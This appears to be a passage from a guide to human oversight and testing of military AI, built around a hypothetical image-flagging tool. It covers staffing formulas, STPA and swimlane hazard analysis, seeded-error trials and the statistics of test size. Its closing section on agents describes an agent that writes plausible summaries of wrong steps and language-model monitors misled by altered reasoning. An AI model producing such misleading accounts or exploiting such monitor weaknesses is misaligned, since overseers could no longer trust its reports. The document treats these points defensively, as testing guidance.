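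The last column should name people or posts, and it should list the power to stop the tool separately from the power to restart it. A single analyst or supervisor should be able to pause the tool without permission, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than continued errors. Restarting it should require the commander and a maintainer to agree that they have found the cause. If a pause could endanger troops, the plan should state who will search the images by hand in the meantime. It should also cover responsibilities outside the ministry. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a responsible-AI checklist for US defence acquisition, includes an agreement with the supplier on who is responsible and who is accountable in different failure scenarios.

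A project team cannot settle every question of authority alone. DSTG, the Australian defence department's science and technology group, used an ethical risk method to examine a planned command system in which one operator would manage several uncrewed vehicles. It found critical policy gaps and recommended that the department address accountability for decisions made by and with AI, as well as training for operators, commanders and developers. When a team finds such gaps, a senior official must be required to respond, or the gaps will remain when the system enters service.

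### Requirements for the interface, staffing and training

Planners can now turn these choices into requirements that a contractor can build to and a tester can check. A requirement such as "The analyst shall maintain effective oversight" is useless because it expresses a hope without specifying anything for the contractor to build.

Interface designers must give the analyst enough information to judge a flag without overwhelming her. The AutoPractices Project recommends involving users in the design, showing the data that led to a target's identification, and avoiding techniques that nudge people towards one answer. In this tool, "confirm" and "reject" should therefore take the same effort, and neither should be preselected. The analyst should be able to open the wider view with one click, since the surrounding road or farmyard may show whether a vehicle is a civilian lorry or an army truck.

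Faas and colleagues add requirements for the job as a whole. Participants in their workshops wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities, meaningful work, and contact with both the AI and other supervisors. The researchers derived twelve design considerations from these needs and a psychological model of good work. An option to pass a difficult flag to a colleague would be a simple way to meet the need for contact with other supervisors. The workshops had only four groups of three participants, so a design team should try the option with its own analysts before relying on it.

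Staffing follows from the time each flag needs. If F is the number of flags per hour, t the seconds needed to examine each one, and u the share of working time available for examining flags, then the number of analysts n must satisfy

n ≥ F × t / (3,600 × u)

Suppose early trials show that analysts need up to 45 seconds for difficult images, and that they spend a quarter of their time on breaks, handovers and the daily sample. With 400 flags an hour, the ministry needs at least 400 × 45 / (3,600 × 0.75) = 6.7 analysts, which rounds up to seven. One analyst can handle 60 flags an hour. If the ministry can afford only two, it must narrow the search area or raise the tool's threshold until no more than 120 flags arrive an hour, and accept that it will miss more vehicles.

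The requirement should limit the number of flags released in any ten-minute period, because an hourly average can hide periods when flags arrive dangerously fast. An analyst who receives 40 flags in an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each, but if 30 of them arrive within five minutes, she has only ten seconds for each of those. The requirement should guarantee her 45 seconds per flag without forcing her to use all of them, since she may need only three seconds to reject a flag on an empty field.

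Training requirements should cover more people than the analyst. Assaad and Hepworth include maintainers, safety staff, designers and developers in the training plan from the outset. A useful requirement might be that, before her first shift, every analyst correctly explains what a score of 0.7 from the tool means and identifies the tool's three most common errors.

All of this costs money, and managers who budget only for software will be tempted to cut it. Tradewind AI's checklist covers budgets for user training, tests of people and machine together, continuous monitoring and the eventual withdrawal of the system. Shanahan explains that armed forces can overlook such costs because, in earlier systems, extensive human intervention compensated for technology that was poorly prepared for its users. He therefore wants human readiness to receive the same attention as technical readiness. If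 analysts have to work harder to make up for a bad interface, the ministry still loses their time and suffers from their mistakes.

### The IEEE framework and its four-stage version

A lifecycle framework helps planners decide when to make and revisit these choices. IEEE published its framework for human decision-making on 4 October 2024 as a white paper, not a technical standard. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations needed to meet legal requirements, guide ethical discussion, and determine human responsibility and accountability across the lifecycle.

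The framework has nine stages and five activities that recur at every stage. The stages can overlap, and some may begin or end at about the same time. Assaad and Hepworth's definitions of their four stages imply roughly the following conversion.

| IEEE stage | Place in the four-stage model | Decision about people for the image-flagging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before system development | Plan | Whether to build it and for which uses |
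| Research and development | Design and develop | What the analyst sees beside a flag |
| Procurement and acquisition | No separate stage | Whether the contract includes trials with analysts and access to logs |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Develop | Which analysts, images and workloads to test |
| Education, training and human–system integration | Repeated at every stage | What each person must know |
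| Political and strategic considerations | Partly in planning | Whether a mistaken strike could escalate a border dispute |
| Operational-level command and control | Deploy | Which areas to search and with how many analysts |
| Tactical employment | Deploy | Whether to confirm or reject a flag, or pause the tool |
| Review, reuse or retirement | No separate stage | Who withdraws the tool and on what evidence |

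In the IEEE framework, education, training and human–system integration are both a stage and one of the five repeated activities. Assaad and Hepworth drop the stage but keep the activity, along with risk assessment and the evaluation of rules. The repetition matters because training that starts only after the interface is finished can only teach people to cope with the interface's faults. Assaad and Hepworth also replace "ethical" with "regulatory" in the activity on rules, so projects that use their shorter model need to discuss elsewhere whether a lawful system is also acceptable.

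Assaad and Hepworth apply the model to a hypothetical AI-enabled command system that connects drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and crewed platforms. The system helps the commander find threats, compare courses of action and monitor the results. During planning, the team sets limits on what the system can do and defines the commander's role. It also identifies the laws that apply, uses technical standards where no rules exist yet, and forecasts risks, including how long legal compliance will take.

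During design, the team repeats this work for each platform, because a rule for aircraft may conflict with one for ground vehicles. It also decides what training people need for each platform and for the combined system. During development, testers try the platforms separately and together, with the commander and other operators taking part. During deployment, the team writes new risk assessments for particular operating environments, since the earlier ones also covered project risks such as delays, and assigns qualified people to maintain the software and vehicles.

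In the example, the system takes no further action if the commander makes no decision about a possible action. This default deserves wider use because an overloaded commander then causes delay rather than an unapproved strike. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance when a missile is approaching, so a design team must choose the default for each function.

Assaad and Hepworth believe that the example demonstrates the model's effectiveness. The example shows that a team can fill in the model for a complicated system, but a hypothetical case cannot show that doing so prevents errors. Most entries also describe tasks, such as "determine" training needs, without a standard for doing them well. Shanahan and the AutoPractices Project use the same nine stages, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because Shanahan, Assaad and Hepworth all contributed to that project. The lifecycle model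 is best used as an agenda, with separate methods for finding what could go wrong at each point.

### Tracing interactions in swimlanes

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe one such method. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point in a project. The three engineers, from the company Synoptix, want design teams to study failures between people and AI before a prototype exists. Their method has five steps:

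1. Draw the activities of each person and system in parallel lanes, like those of a swimming pool, with arrows to show what follows what.
2. Mark each arrow that crosses between a human lane and a machine lane.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each crossing.
4. Reword the relevant failures for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

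The activities in each lane follow a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The machine may complete its cycle much faster than the person, and the diagram shows this mismatch.

For step three, Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of questions. One compares what the designer intended with what the user does, under the headings use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The other concerns the machine's output:

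- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable output?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input produce the same output each time?
- Stability: how much does a small change in the input alter the output?
- Uncertainty: how does the system handle and report confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the intended conditions?

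The example is an invented air traffic control tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. The analysis identified three potential problems with the tool's recommendations. They could change too often, be impossible for the controller to understand, or take too long to understand. The engineers found that one of these problems might lead the controller to ignore the tool from then on (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). They also found two possible causes of that problem, which were data from the edge of the tool's intended operating conditions and a schedule that changed in response to small changes in the input.

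For the image-flagging tool, a diagram would have lanes for the tool, the analyst and the commander. The most important crossing is where a flag appears on the analyst's screen. Asking the questions at this crossing reveals at least three hazards, each of which leads to a requirement. The numbers are invented and would need trials to support them.

| Question | Hazard | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
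| Stability | A parked truck's score moves between 0.69 and 0.71, so its flag keeps disappearing and returning until the analyst ignores it | A flag that appears at 0.70 stays until the analyst decides or the score falls below 0.60; in test footage of parked vehicles, no flag reappears within ten minutes |
| Robustness, leading to disuse | Wrong flags multiply at dusk, and the analyst stops examining any of them closely | The tool labels every image taken with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and sends it to a separate queue |
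| Uncertainty | A score of 0.7 looks the same for a sharp image and a hazy one, so the analyst trusts both equally | The screen displays image quality beside the score; nine out of ten trained analysts correctly identify the less reliable flag in paired examples |

The first requirement uses two thresholds so that a small change cannot switch the flag on and off. Engineers call this hysteresis, and Larwood and colleagues recommend it for unstable outputs. They also acknowledge that a system may not detect that it has reached the edge of its intended conditions. The second requirement avoids this problem because the tool can calculate the sun's height from the time and place, without judging the image. It cannot identify an unfamiliar type of lorry this way.

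None of the six questions about output covers advice that the controller cannot understand in time, although this problem is central to the air traffic example. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their lists are exhaustive, and they suggest adding other questions, for example on timing. A team studying the image-flagging tool should add a question about timing, because otherwise it could complete the analysis without noticing that the analyst has nine seconds for each flag.

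### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that starts from how a system is controlled rather than from the sequence of work. It is based on the idea that a loss can occur because people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if no component breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes cases in which every part of a control loop works properly but the conditions and the system's state still lead to an unsafe action.

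The team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. For the tool, the losses include the deaths of civilians and troops. One hazard is that the intelligence picture shows a civilian vehicle as military, and another is that it omits a military vehicle the tool has found. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) shows how to invert each hazard into a constraint, so the first becomes "the intelligence picture must not show a civilian vehicle as military".

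That paper also sets two constraints on mismatches between an AI model's capabilities and its safeguards. The first prevents a mismatch, and the second states what must happen if one occurs anyway. The same approach works for workload. Flags must not reach any analyst faster than the rate at which testers have shown that analysts perform adequately. If they do, the system must detect this and either bring in more analysts or hold back the excess.

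Next, the team draws the control structure. People and organisations with authority go at the top, and the things they control go below. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. The commander sets the search area and the workload. The analyst confirms or rejects flags and can exclude an area. The developers, also in the diagram, change the model and its threshold. A missing upward arrow is a finding. For example, if the developers never hear how many flags their last update produced, they control the analyst's workload without knowing it.

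In the third step, the team considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Someone may fail to take a necessary action; take an action that causes harm; act too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop too soon or continue too long. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a civil example of the failure to act. A caseworker has the power to overturn a wrong recommendation about a citizen's benefits but does not use it, perhaps because of automation bias. This omission, combined with opaque software, too much trust in automation and an error in the model, causes the citizen to lose their eligibility.

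In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios that explain why a reasonable person might act unsafely, and derives requirements from them. The table applies the four categories to the analyst's control actions.

| Unsafe control action | Example | Loss scenario | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | Analyst fails to reject a flag on a civilian lorry | A burst of flags leaves her nine seconds for each | The queue releases no more than ten flags to an analyst in any ten minutes and allows at least 45 seconds to examine each |
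| Taken when harmful | Analyst rejects a flag on a real rocket launcher | Her supervisor praises fast work, and nobody sees rejected flags again | A second analyst receives every rejected flag within five kilometres of troops within two minutes |
| Wrong time or order | Analyst withdraws a confirmation after the commander has acted on it | The commander's display does not update | A withdrawal reaches every display within five seconds and blocks any pending order that relies on the flag |
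| Wrong duration | Analyst excludes a foggy valley and the exclusion continues after the fog lifts | The shift changes, and the screen does not show the exclusion | Each exclusion remains visible and ends after 30 minutes unless an analyst renews it |

The wrong-duration category applies only to actions that last for some time, such as an exclusion or a pause, and not to a rejection, which happens in an instant. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* describes errors of timing and duration as potentially the hardest to overcome, because AI can operate much faster than the people who control it. In the example, a withdrawal that takes a minute may be fast enough when the commander is compiling a daily report, but useless when he is directing a drone.

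The team would then consider the commander and the developers. If the developers lower the threshold without telling the commander, they take a harmful action because they lack feedback. The ministry could require the developers to run each update on the previous month's images and report the expected number of flags. The commander would have to approve a staffing plan for that number before the update went live.

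### What each method finds, costs and misses

The swimlane method helps more with the machine's output, while STPA helps more with timing, omissions and the wider organisation. The swimlane questions lead designers to consider flickering flags and misleading scores, which an STPA team might discover only when explaining why the analyst failed to reject something. But because Larwood and colleagues concentrate on crossings between people and AI, designers using their method can overlook a commander who rewards speed, since he affects the analyst without using the tool. Larwood and colleagues leave the human–machine interface in general to human-factors engineering and the system's overall performance to safety engineering.

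For a small system, the two methods start with a similar amount of work. A swimlane team has six questions about output and three about misuse, abuse and disuse for each crossing between the tool and the people, so three crossings produce 27 questions. If there are eight control actions between the commander, analyst and developers, an STPA team has 32 combinations to consider. After that, the swimlane team must trace each failure through the diagram, for which Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure. The STPA team must write several scenarios for many of its unsafe actions, and needs people who know how the commander and the developers really work.

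Both methods depend on an accurate diagram. An official account may show the analyst examining each image, although on busy nights she and a colleague split the queue and approve each other's easy flags. A team that interviews only managers would miss this. An AI agent that chooses its own sequence of actions would be even harder to map in swimlanes. With STPA, the team could at least specify what the agent may do and who can stop it.

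Neither method shows how likely a hazard is or whether 45 seconds is the right minimum. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their approach on an invented system and do not compare the hazards it finds with those found by another method, so the choice between the methods rests on their logic rather than measured results. For the image-flagging tool, it makes sense to start with STPA, because its control structure shows whether someone has responsibility without authority or feedback. The team can then apply the swimlane questions to the few points where the content of the machine's output matters most. If the team has time for only one analysis, STPA covers more of the decisions that would be hard to change later.

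Whichever method it uses, the team should link each requirement to the hazard it addresses, because a later assurance case will depend on that link. Otherwise someone trying to save money may remove the 45-second minimum without realising what it prevents.

### Signs of a poor design

A reviewer can recognise some bad designs before any formal test. The clearest case is a veto that the operator has no time to use. A veto can work only if

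time to notice + time to judge + time to act ≤ time until the effect becomes irreversible

Suppose the commander can launch a drone strike 20 seconds after a confirmed flag reaches his display, but an analyst needs 35 seconds to notice a mistake and withdraw the flag. In the fastest cases, she would be too late to prevent the launch. The designers could delay the launch, speed up the withdrawal or require an independent check before launch. If they do none of these, they should not count her ability to withdraw the flag as a safeguard. The Tempe car had a more extreme version of this fault, as its alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

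A less obvious problem is an interface that makes one choice take more effort than another. Suppose the analyst can confirm a flag with one click but must type a reason to reject it, which takes 20 seconds. At nine seconds per flag, each rejection uses up the time for two other flags, so she has an incentive to agree. The designers can still collect reasons by offering a short list after the rejection has taken effect, or by asking her about a sample of her rejections at the end of the shift.

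Defaults need the same attention. If an unexamined flag passes automatically after 30 seconds, an analyst who falls behind approves flags by doing nothing, and the record may not distinguish them from the flags she examined. Holding back unexamined flags is safer when a flag could contribute to a strike, provided the supervisor can see the backlog growing.

Documents can also reveal a poor design. A responsibility chart may assign the power to stop the tool to "the user" or to a committee that meets monthly. A risk register may list automation bias with "training" as the only response, even though the interface and workload encourage the bias. A staffing plan may assume the workload of an average hour, or analysts who never take breaks. In each case the reviewer can ask for what is missing, such as a named person, a changed display or a peak workload estimate, and a team that has done the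 work should be able to supply it within a day.

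## Testing people and machine together before use

A design team can specify that an analyst gets 45 seconds for each flag, but only a test with real analysts can show whether that is enough. The analysts have to use the tool during the test, because someone who finds every vehicle in unmarked images may still accept a wrong box that the software drew.

### The person as part of the system under test

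Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, argue that the system under test should include the people whose actions affect its performance, along with their training and their understanding of the machine. Their paper records a session at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. They point out that armed forces often rely on people to correct the machine's errors without effectively testing whether people do. Testers also often overlook cases where a person overrules a correct output.

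A simple formula combines both mistakes:

share of correct results = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the share of the tool's flags that are correct, r is the share of correct flags that the analyst wrongly rejects, and d is the share of wrong flags that she catches. Helmer and colleagues compare a machine that is 95 per cent reliable, but whose errors people struggle to correct, with one that is 90 per cent reliable and works better with its users. They give no figures for the users, but invented ones show how the second machine can produce better results. If the analyst catches 20 per cent of the first machine's wrong flags and rejects 2 per cent of its correct ones, she and the machine together judge 94.1 per cent of flags correctly. If she catches 80 per cent of the second machine's wrong flags and rejects 1 per cent of its correct ones, the figure is 97.1 per cent.

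With the first tool, her review makes the results slightly worse than accepting every flag. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × d is greater than a × r, so with that tool she would have to catch more than 38 per cent of the wrong flags. The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although their consequences differ.

Analysts who form part of a system differ from one another, learn and get tired, whereas copies of a program behave much alike. Helmer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still cannot reliably predict how people will behave even with simple systems. A test result therefore applies to a described group of trained people working under stated conditions. The purpose of such tests also needs explaining. In the Seoul audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly in testing, more people disagreed than agreed that human-centred testing involves measuring human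 performance.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), by a National Academies committee advising the US Air Force, explains how human–machine teaming changes testing. With older aircraft, extensive testing and use taught crews how the equipment was likely to fail and what to do about it. AI systems are harder to learn because they may fail unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data. The division of work can also shift, since people may hand more tasks to a machine as they grow more confident in it, so a test at delivery measures only how the work is divided at that time. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for setting and assessing measures of how well people and systems work together.

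US rules already require some of this testing. A 2020 instruction, quoted in guidance from the US defence department (DoD, 2023), requires developmental tests in which actual operators carry out whole scenarios in a controlled environment. DoD's guidebook for such tests, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends examining calibrated trust and teaming during development to avoid costly rework. For the later operational tests, a DoD manual (2024) requires testers to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human–machine team.

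### Test results from 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies build AI tools for managing air battles and military operators try them. In the second experiment, the tools produced more output than people could check. According to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and these were about as accurate as people's. An operator spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 of them.

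The third experiment, in Las Vegas in September 2025, included operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, six company teams and one Air Force team. In the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

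These figures do not show that the tool would outperform a practised staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally used. The company that made the best tool had also reformatted the briefing material for its software. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

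The comparison also calls for caution because the organisers set the average human result against the best of several tools, and the top score in any group probably owes something to luck. More importantly, neither account reports how people and a tool performed together. If 3 per cent of the best tool's plans were invalid, a commander would need to know how many of those the operators would have stopped. One participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them had increased her trust. Her comment shows that reliance can change within a single experiment, but not whether she trusted the right plans.

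A newer experiment, described by Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, made a more informative comparison between a crew's runs with and without the companies' tools. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing the operators' workload during the event in July 2026. The project's lead scientist concluded that a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources, but the official account gives no figures for workload or errors. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, Host (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying in July that analysis of a related experiment from May 2026 was continuing and that initial trends showed faster decisions.

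Developers and operators worked side by side in the July experiment. This helps a company improve its product quickly but makes for a poor acceptance test, because a developer can explain away a confusing screen.

### A procedure for the image-flagging tool

Helmer and colleagues argue for human-centred testing but do not prescribe a protocol. The defence ministry could build one around the requirements set at the design stage, starting by deciding which results would count as a pass.

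**Set the pass marks.** CNAS (2025) recommends that US programme offices revise their performance measures with testers and operators from an early stage, since good technical scores may not mean good operational performance. The ministry can do this during development, but it must fix the measures and pass marks before the final test. Otherwise, officials who have already paid for the tool may discover that 76 per cent was acceptable after all. For the final test, the ministry might require that:

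- the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the detection share is at least 80 per cent, in daylight and at 60 flags an hour;
- the upper end of the interval for wrongful rejections is no more than 5 per cent;
- at least 95 per cent of withdrawn confirmations reach the commander before he can act on them.

Someone also has to justify the choice of 80 per cent. At 60 flags an hour around the clock, with 5 per cent of them wrong, the tool raises 72 wrong flags a day. If 80 per cent of those are detected, about 14 a day still get through. The approving commander should say whether the later checks can handle that many.

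**Test users and conditions should be representative.** The testers should draw analysts at random from the units that will use the tool, including night shifts and recent trainees, and give them the same training as other users. The images should come from the regions and seasons in the statement of intended use. Under the DoD manual, the independent test data must share no items with the data used to train, tune or first test the model, and testers must not show the test data to the developers. The test data should also include unfamiliar examples and may include erroneous inputs, according to the manual.

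The National Academies propose comparing the person and machine together with the person alone, the machine alone and the previous version of the combination. Testers can calculate the machine-alone result by treating every flag as confirmed. For the other comparisons, they should divide the images into sets of similar difficulty and rotate the sets among the analysts, so that nobody sees an image twice and benefits from remembering it.

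The comparison should use the same amount of working time as well as the same images. The ministry's ten analysts might outperform the tool on the 2,000 images they can examine in a day and still find fewer vehicles overall, because they never open the other 8,000. An early version of the tool may also perform worse than the method it is meant to replace, which the committee says happens often with AI models. That is a reason to continue development and delay release.

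In a seeded-error test, testers mix outputs they know to be wrong with ordinary ones and count how many of the wrong ones analysts catch. Approval rates cannot replace this count. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, observe that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. Testers can tell these causes apart with seeded errors because they know which outputs analysts should reject. The paper recommends measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why.

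The errors planted in the test should be ones the tool really makes. A box around an empty field is too easy to spot, and a test full of such boxes would overstate how well analysts catch errors. Testers can collect real errors by running the tool on images whose contents they know, for instance because they parked the vehicles themselves. They need both wrong flags and missed vehicles, and should report results separately for greenhouses, civilian lorries and other common errors. If they drop every image on which experts disagree, they remove some of the cases in which analysts most need help.

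Tests should include pressure and poor inputs, because tests in good conditions would tend to favour the most automated design. According to research reviewed by Richard and colleagues, greater automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. The analysts should work at the permitted 60 flags an hour, then in bursts, then at a rate the queue is supposed to prevent. The testers can also use dusk or hazy images, delay a report from another source or cut the link to the commander.

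The ministry cannot test every combination precisely. Three workloads and four kinds of image make 12 combinations, so an analyst who sees 25 wrong flags would see about two in each. The pass mark should therefore apply to the conditions in which the ministry plans to use the tool. The ministry can run smaller trials in other conditions to look for a sudden drop in performance, and exclude those conditions from the permitted use until it has better evidence.

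### Measures of joint performance

| Measure | Definition | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection share | Wrong outputs the person catches, divided by all wrong outputs in the test | Seed wrong flags and missed vehicles, and count each kind separately | Averaging easy and hard errors |
| Wrongful rejection | Correct outputs the person rejects, divided by all correct outputs shown | Include correct flags on objects that the testers have identified independently | Leaving it out, so that general suspicion looks like skill |
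| Workload | The demand a task makes on a person compared with what they can handle | Use ratings such as NASA's Task Load Index, eye tracking or a small side task | Assuming that less is always better |
| Situation awareness | What the person knows about the current situation and what is likely to happen next | Pause the scenario, hide the screen and ask factual questions | Asking only how confident they feel |
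| Time to intervene | Time from the first visible sign of a problem until the correction takes effect | Compare timestamps from every display involved | Reporting only the average |

Documents differ in what they mean by "workload." The DoD manual uses it to mean how much work the system can handle, although elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. A contractor could therefore report an excellent "workload" result without asking any analysts how tired they were. Low human workload is also ambiguous, because an analyst may have time to think or may have stopped paying attention.

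Questions about situation awareness should cover the tool as well as the terrain. Richard and colleagues say a supervisor needs to understand the system's current state, its likely next actions and the limits of its performance. The testers could ask the analyst which areas she has excluded, what kind of flags she expects if the drone turns towards the town, and whether the tool is reliable in this haze. The last two questions also measure her ability to predict how the system will behave, which is one of Boardman and McNeish's dimensions of human control.

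Time to intervene deserves particular attention because, in the studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues review, available time is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and it often matters more than experience. Average intervention times can hide failures. Suppose a confirmation becomes irreversible after 20 seconds, and analysts withdraw eight wrong confirmations after 12 seconds and two after 42 seconds. The average is 18 seconds, which is within the limit, but two of the ten withdrawals came too late.

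### How many analysts a test needs

Tests of AI software often use huge numbers of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect most tests with people to have tens of participants at best. The number of analysts in the test can determine whether the ministry has enough evidence to approve the tool.

Suppose that 12 analysts each see 25 wrong flags among many correct ones, and together catch 258 of the 300, a detection share of 86 per cent. The ministry's pass mark applies to the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for that share, because another group of analysts might have done worse by chance. A 95 per cent interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would include the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

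If each of the 300 decisions were independent, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, would be

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.86 × 0.14 / 300) = 0.020

where p is the measured share and n the number of wrong flags. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4 percentage points. It therefore runs from about 82 to 90 per cent, and the analysts appear to pass.

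But the decisions are not independent, because a careful analyst tends to do better than a careless one across all flags. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between analysts. With an average detection share of 86 per cent, even a ρ of 0.1 means that analysts' true detection shares have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an analyst one standard deviation below average catches only 75 per cent.

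The testers can correct for this with the design effect, which is

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong flags per analyst. With 25 flags each, D = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 300 decisions contain only as much information as 300 / 3.4, or about 88, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.4 to 0.037, and the interval widens to about 79–93 per cent. The analysts now fail, even though they caught exactly the same number of errors.

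With 30 analysts who each see ten wrong flags, D falls to 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If they also catch 258 of the 300 flags, the standard error is 0.028 and the interval is about 81–91 per cent, which is a pass.

| Test (258 of 300 caught) | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 analysts, 25 flags each, treated as independent | 1.0 | 300 | 82–90% | Apparent pass |
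| 12 analysts, 25 flags each, ρ = 0.1 | 3.4 | 88 | 79–93% | Fail |
| 30 analysts, 10 flags each, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 81–91% | Pass |

Even if each of the 12 analysts saw an unlimited number of flags and the result was still 86 per cent, the lower end would stay just under 80 per cent, because the uncertainty about how other analysts would perform would remain. Testing a group of 30 need not take more working time. If 5 per cent of all flags are wrong, both designs require 6,000 flags in total, or 100 analyst-hours at 60 flags an hour. The ministry would release 30 people for a little over three hours each instead of 12 people for more than eight.

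However, the 30 analysts would not pass if ρ were 0.2, because their lower bound would fall to about 79 per cent. The testers should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot and check it against the final results. With so few analysts, a statistician would also replace 1.96 with a slightly larger number, which lowers the 12 analysts' bound to about 78 per cent and leaves the 30 analysts' bound just above 80. The plan should specify the formula in advance, because such details can decide a close result. The test should also use many different images. Even 30 analysts judging the same ten wrong flags would provide little evidence about how analysts handle other wrong flags.

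Failing the test means the ministry has not yet shown that analysts catch at least 80 per cent of wrong flags, but it does not prove that they catch fewer. A larger test may be reasonable, but repeating small ones until one passes by chance is not.

### Volunteers, short trials and expected errors

A sample-size formula cannot correct for unrepresentative participants. Analysts who volunteer to test new software may be keener and more skilled than their colleagues, and the contractor may suggest people who already like the tool. Such a group could score 86 per cent when the unit's average is 75. The bias can also run the other way. In DASH, operators faced problems outside their training, which made people look worse in comparison with the tools. Selecting analysts at random from the duty roster is a better safeguard than asking for experts, and the testers should report how many of those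 selected refused or dropped out.

People are often alert in a short trial because the task is new and they are not yet used to a tool that is nearly always right. The 30-analyst design makes this problem worse because it gains precision by giving each person less time. The ministry could let the analysts use the new version on ordinary work for several weeks before the test, with full manual checks as a backup. It could also ask some of them to work an eight-hour shift, then compare their performance in the first and last hours.

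Participants who expect errors are harder to deal with. If the testers saved time by making half of the flags wrong, each analyst would see 25 wrong flags among 50 in less than an hour, but she would also learn to doubt every flag. She would probably catch a larger share of the wrong flags than she would in service, where only one flag in 20 is wrong, and she might also reject more correct ones. The testers should keep the error rate realistic and spread the seeded flags over normal shifts. They can obtain the analysts' consent by telling them that some shifts will contain test items without saying which. A separate officer must remove the seeded flags before anything enters the real intelligence picture.

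### What simulation cannot show

Simulation lets testers safely repeat rare events, such as a convoy of refugees in old army trucks. The DoD manual encourages combining live, virtual and computer-generated elements for this reason. But a simulation can include only what someone has thought of and managed to model. In the third DASH experiment, the software could not represent the weather fully, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that looked good in that experiment might still have produced poor plans in a real storm.

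Simulated people are an even weaker substitute. Helmer and colleagues consider effective modelling of human–machine teams highly desirable but report that nobody can yet produce validated models. If a programmer assumes that a simulated analyst catches 80 per cent of wrong flags, the simulation will only reproduce that figure, however many times it is run. The ministry can use such models to estimate how long the queue will grow on a busy night, but the results should not count towards the pass mark.

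Even with real analysts, a simulator cannot fully reproduce fear, responsibility for deaths or pressure from a commander who wants an immediate answer. An enemy may also notice which disguises work against the tool and use them more. A field exercise with real drones, staged vehicles and the usual chain of command would reveal some of these effects. The exercise will include only a few rare errors, so its results deserve less weight on those than on pressure and communications.

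### Testing the supervision of agents

If the ministry replaces the tool with an AI agent that plans its own searches, the testers must seed errors in the agent's steps as well as in its final output. An agent may write a plausible summary after querying the wrong database or sending a drone to the wrong valley. The testers must also record whether the analyst noticed each wrong step before the agent acted on it.

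Agents also differ between runs and may keep information from earlier work. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent with memory changes from one week to the next, even without a declared update. Testers should save the agent's memory at the start of each trial, repeat the trial from that saved memory to measure variation between runs, and then repeat it with the memory of an agent that has been in use for a month. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference between two runs for a difference between two analysts.

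People, rather than another language model, should settle the correct answers for the seeded steps, even though they would need a long time to read the logs. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased the false-positive rates of language models judging its work by up to 90 per cent. They consider such models better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

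There are still no established methods for testing the supervisor. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices for AI and listed the ability to supervise an agent among the assumptions under strain. They did not assess ways to demonstrate this ability, because that requires studies with human participants, which their collection of practices did not include. The DoD's 2024 manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. In the meantime, the ministry could require the analyst's approval before every drone flight and every report to the commander, and test those approvals with seeded errors, as it does for flags.

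## Making and judging the assurance case

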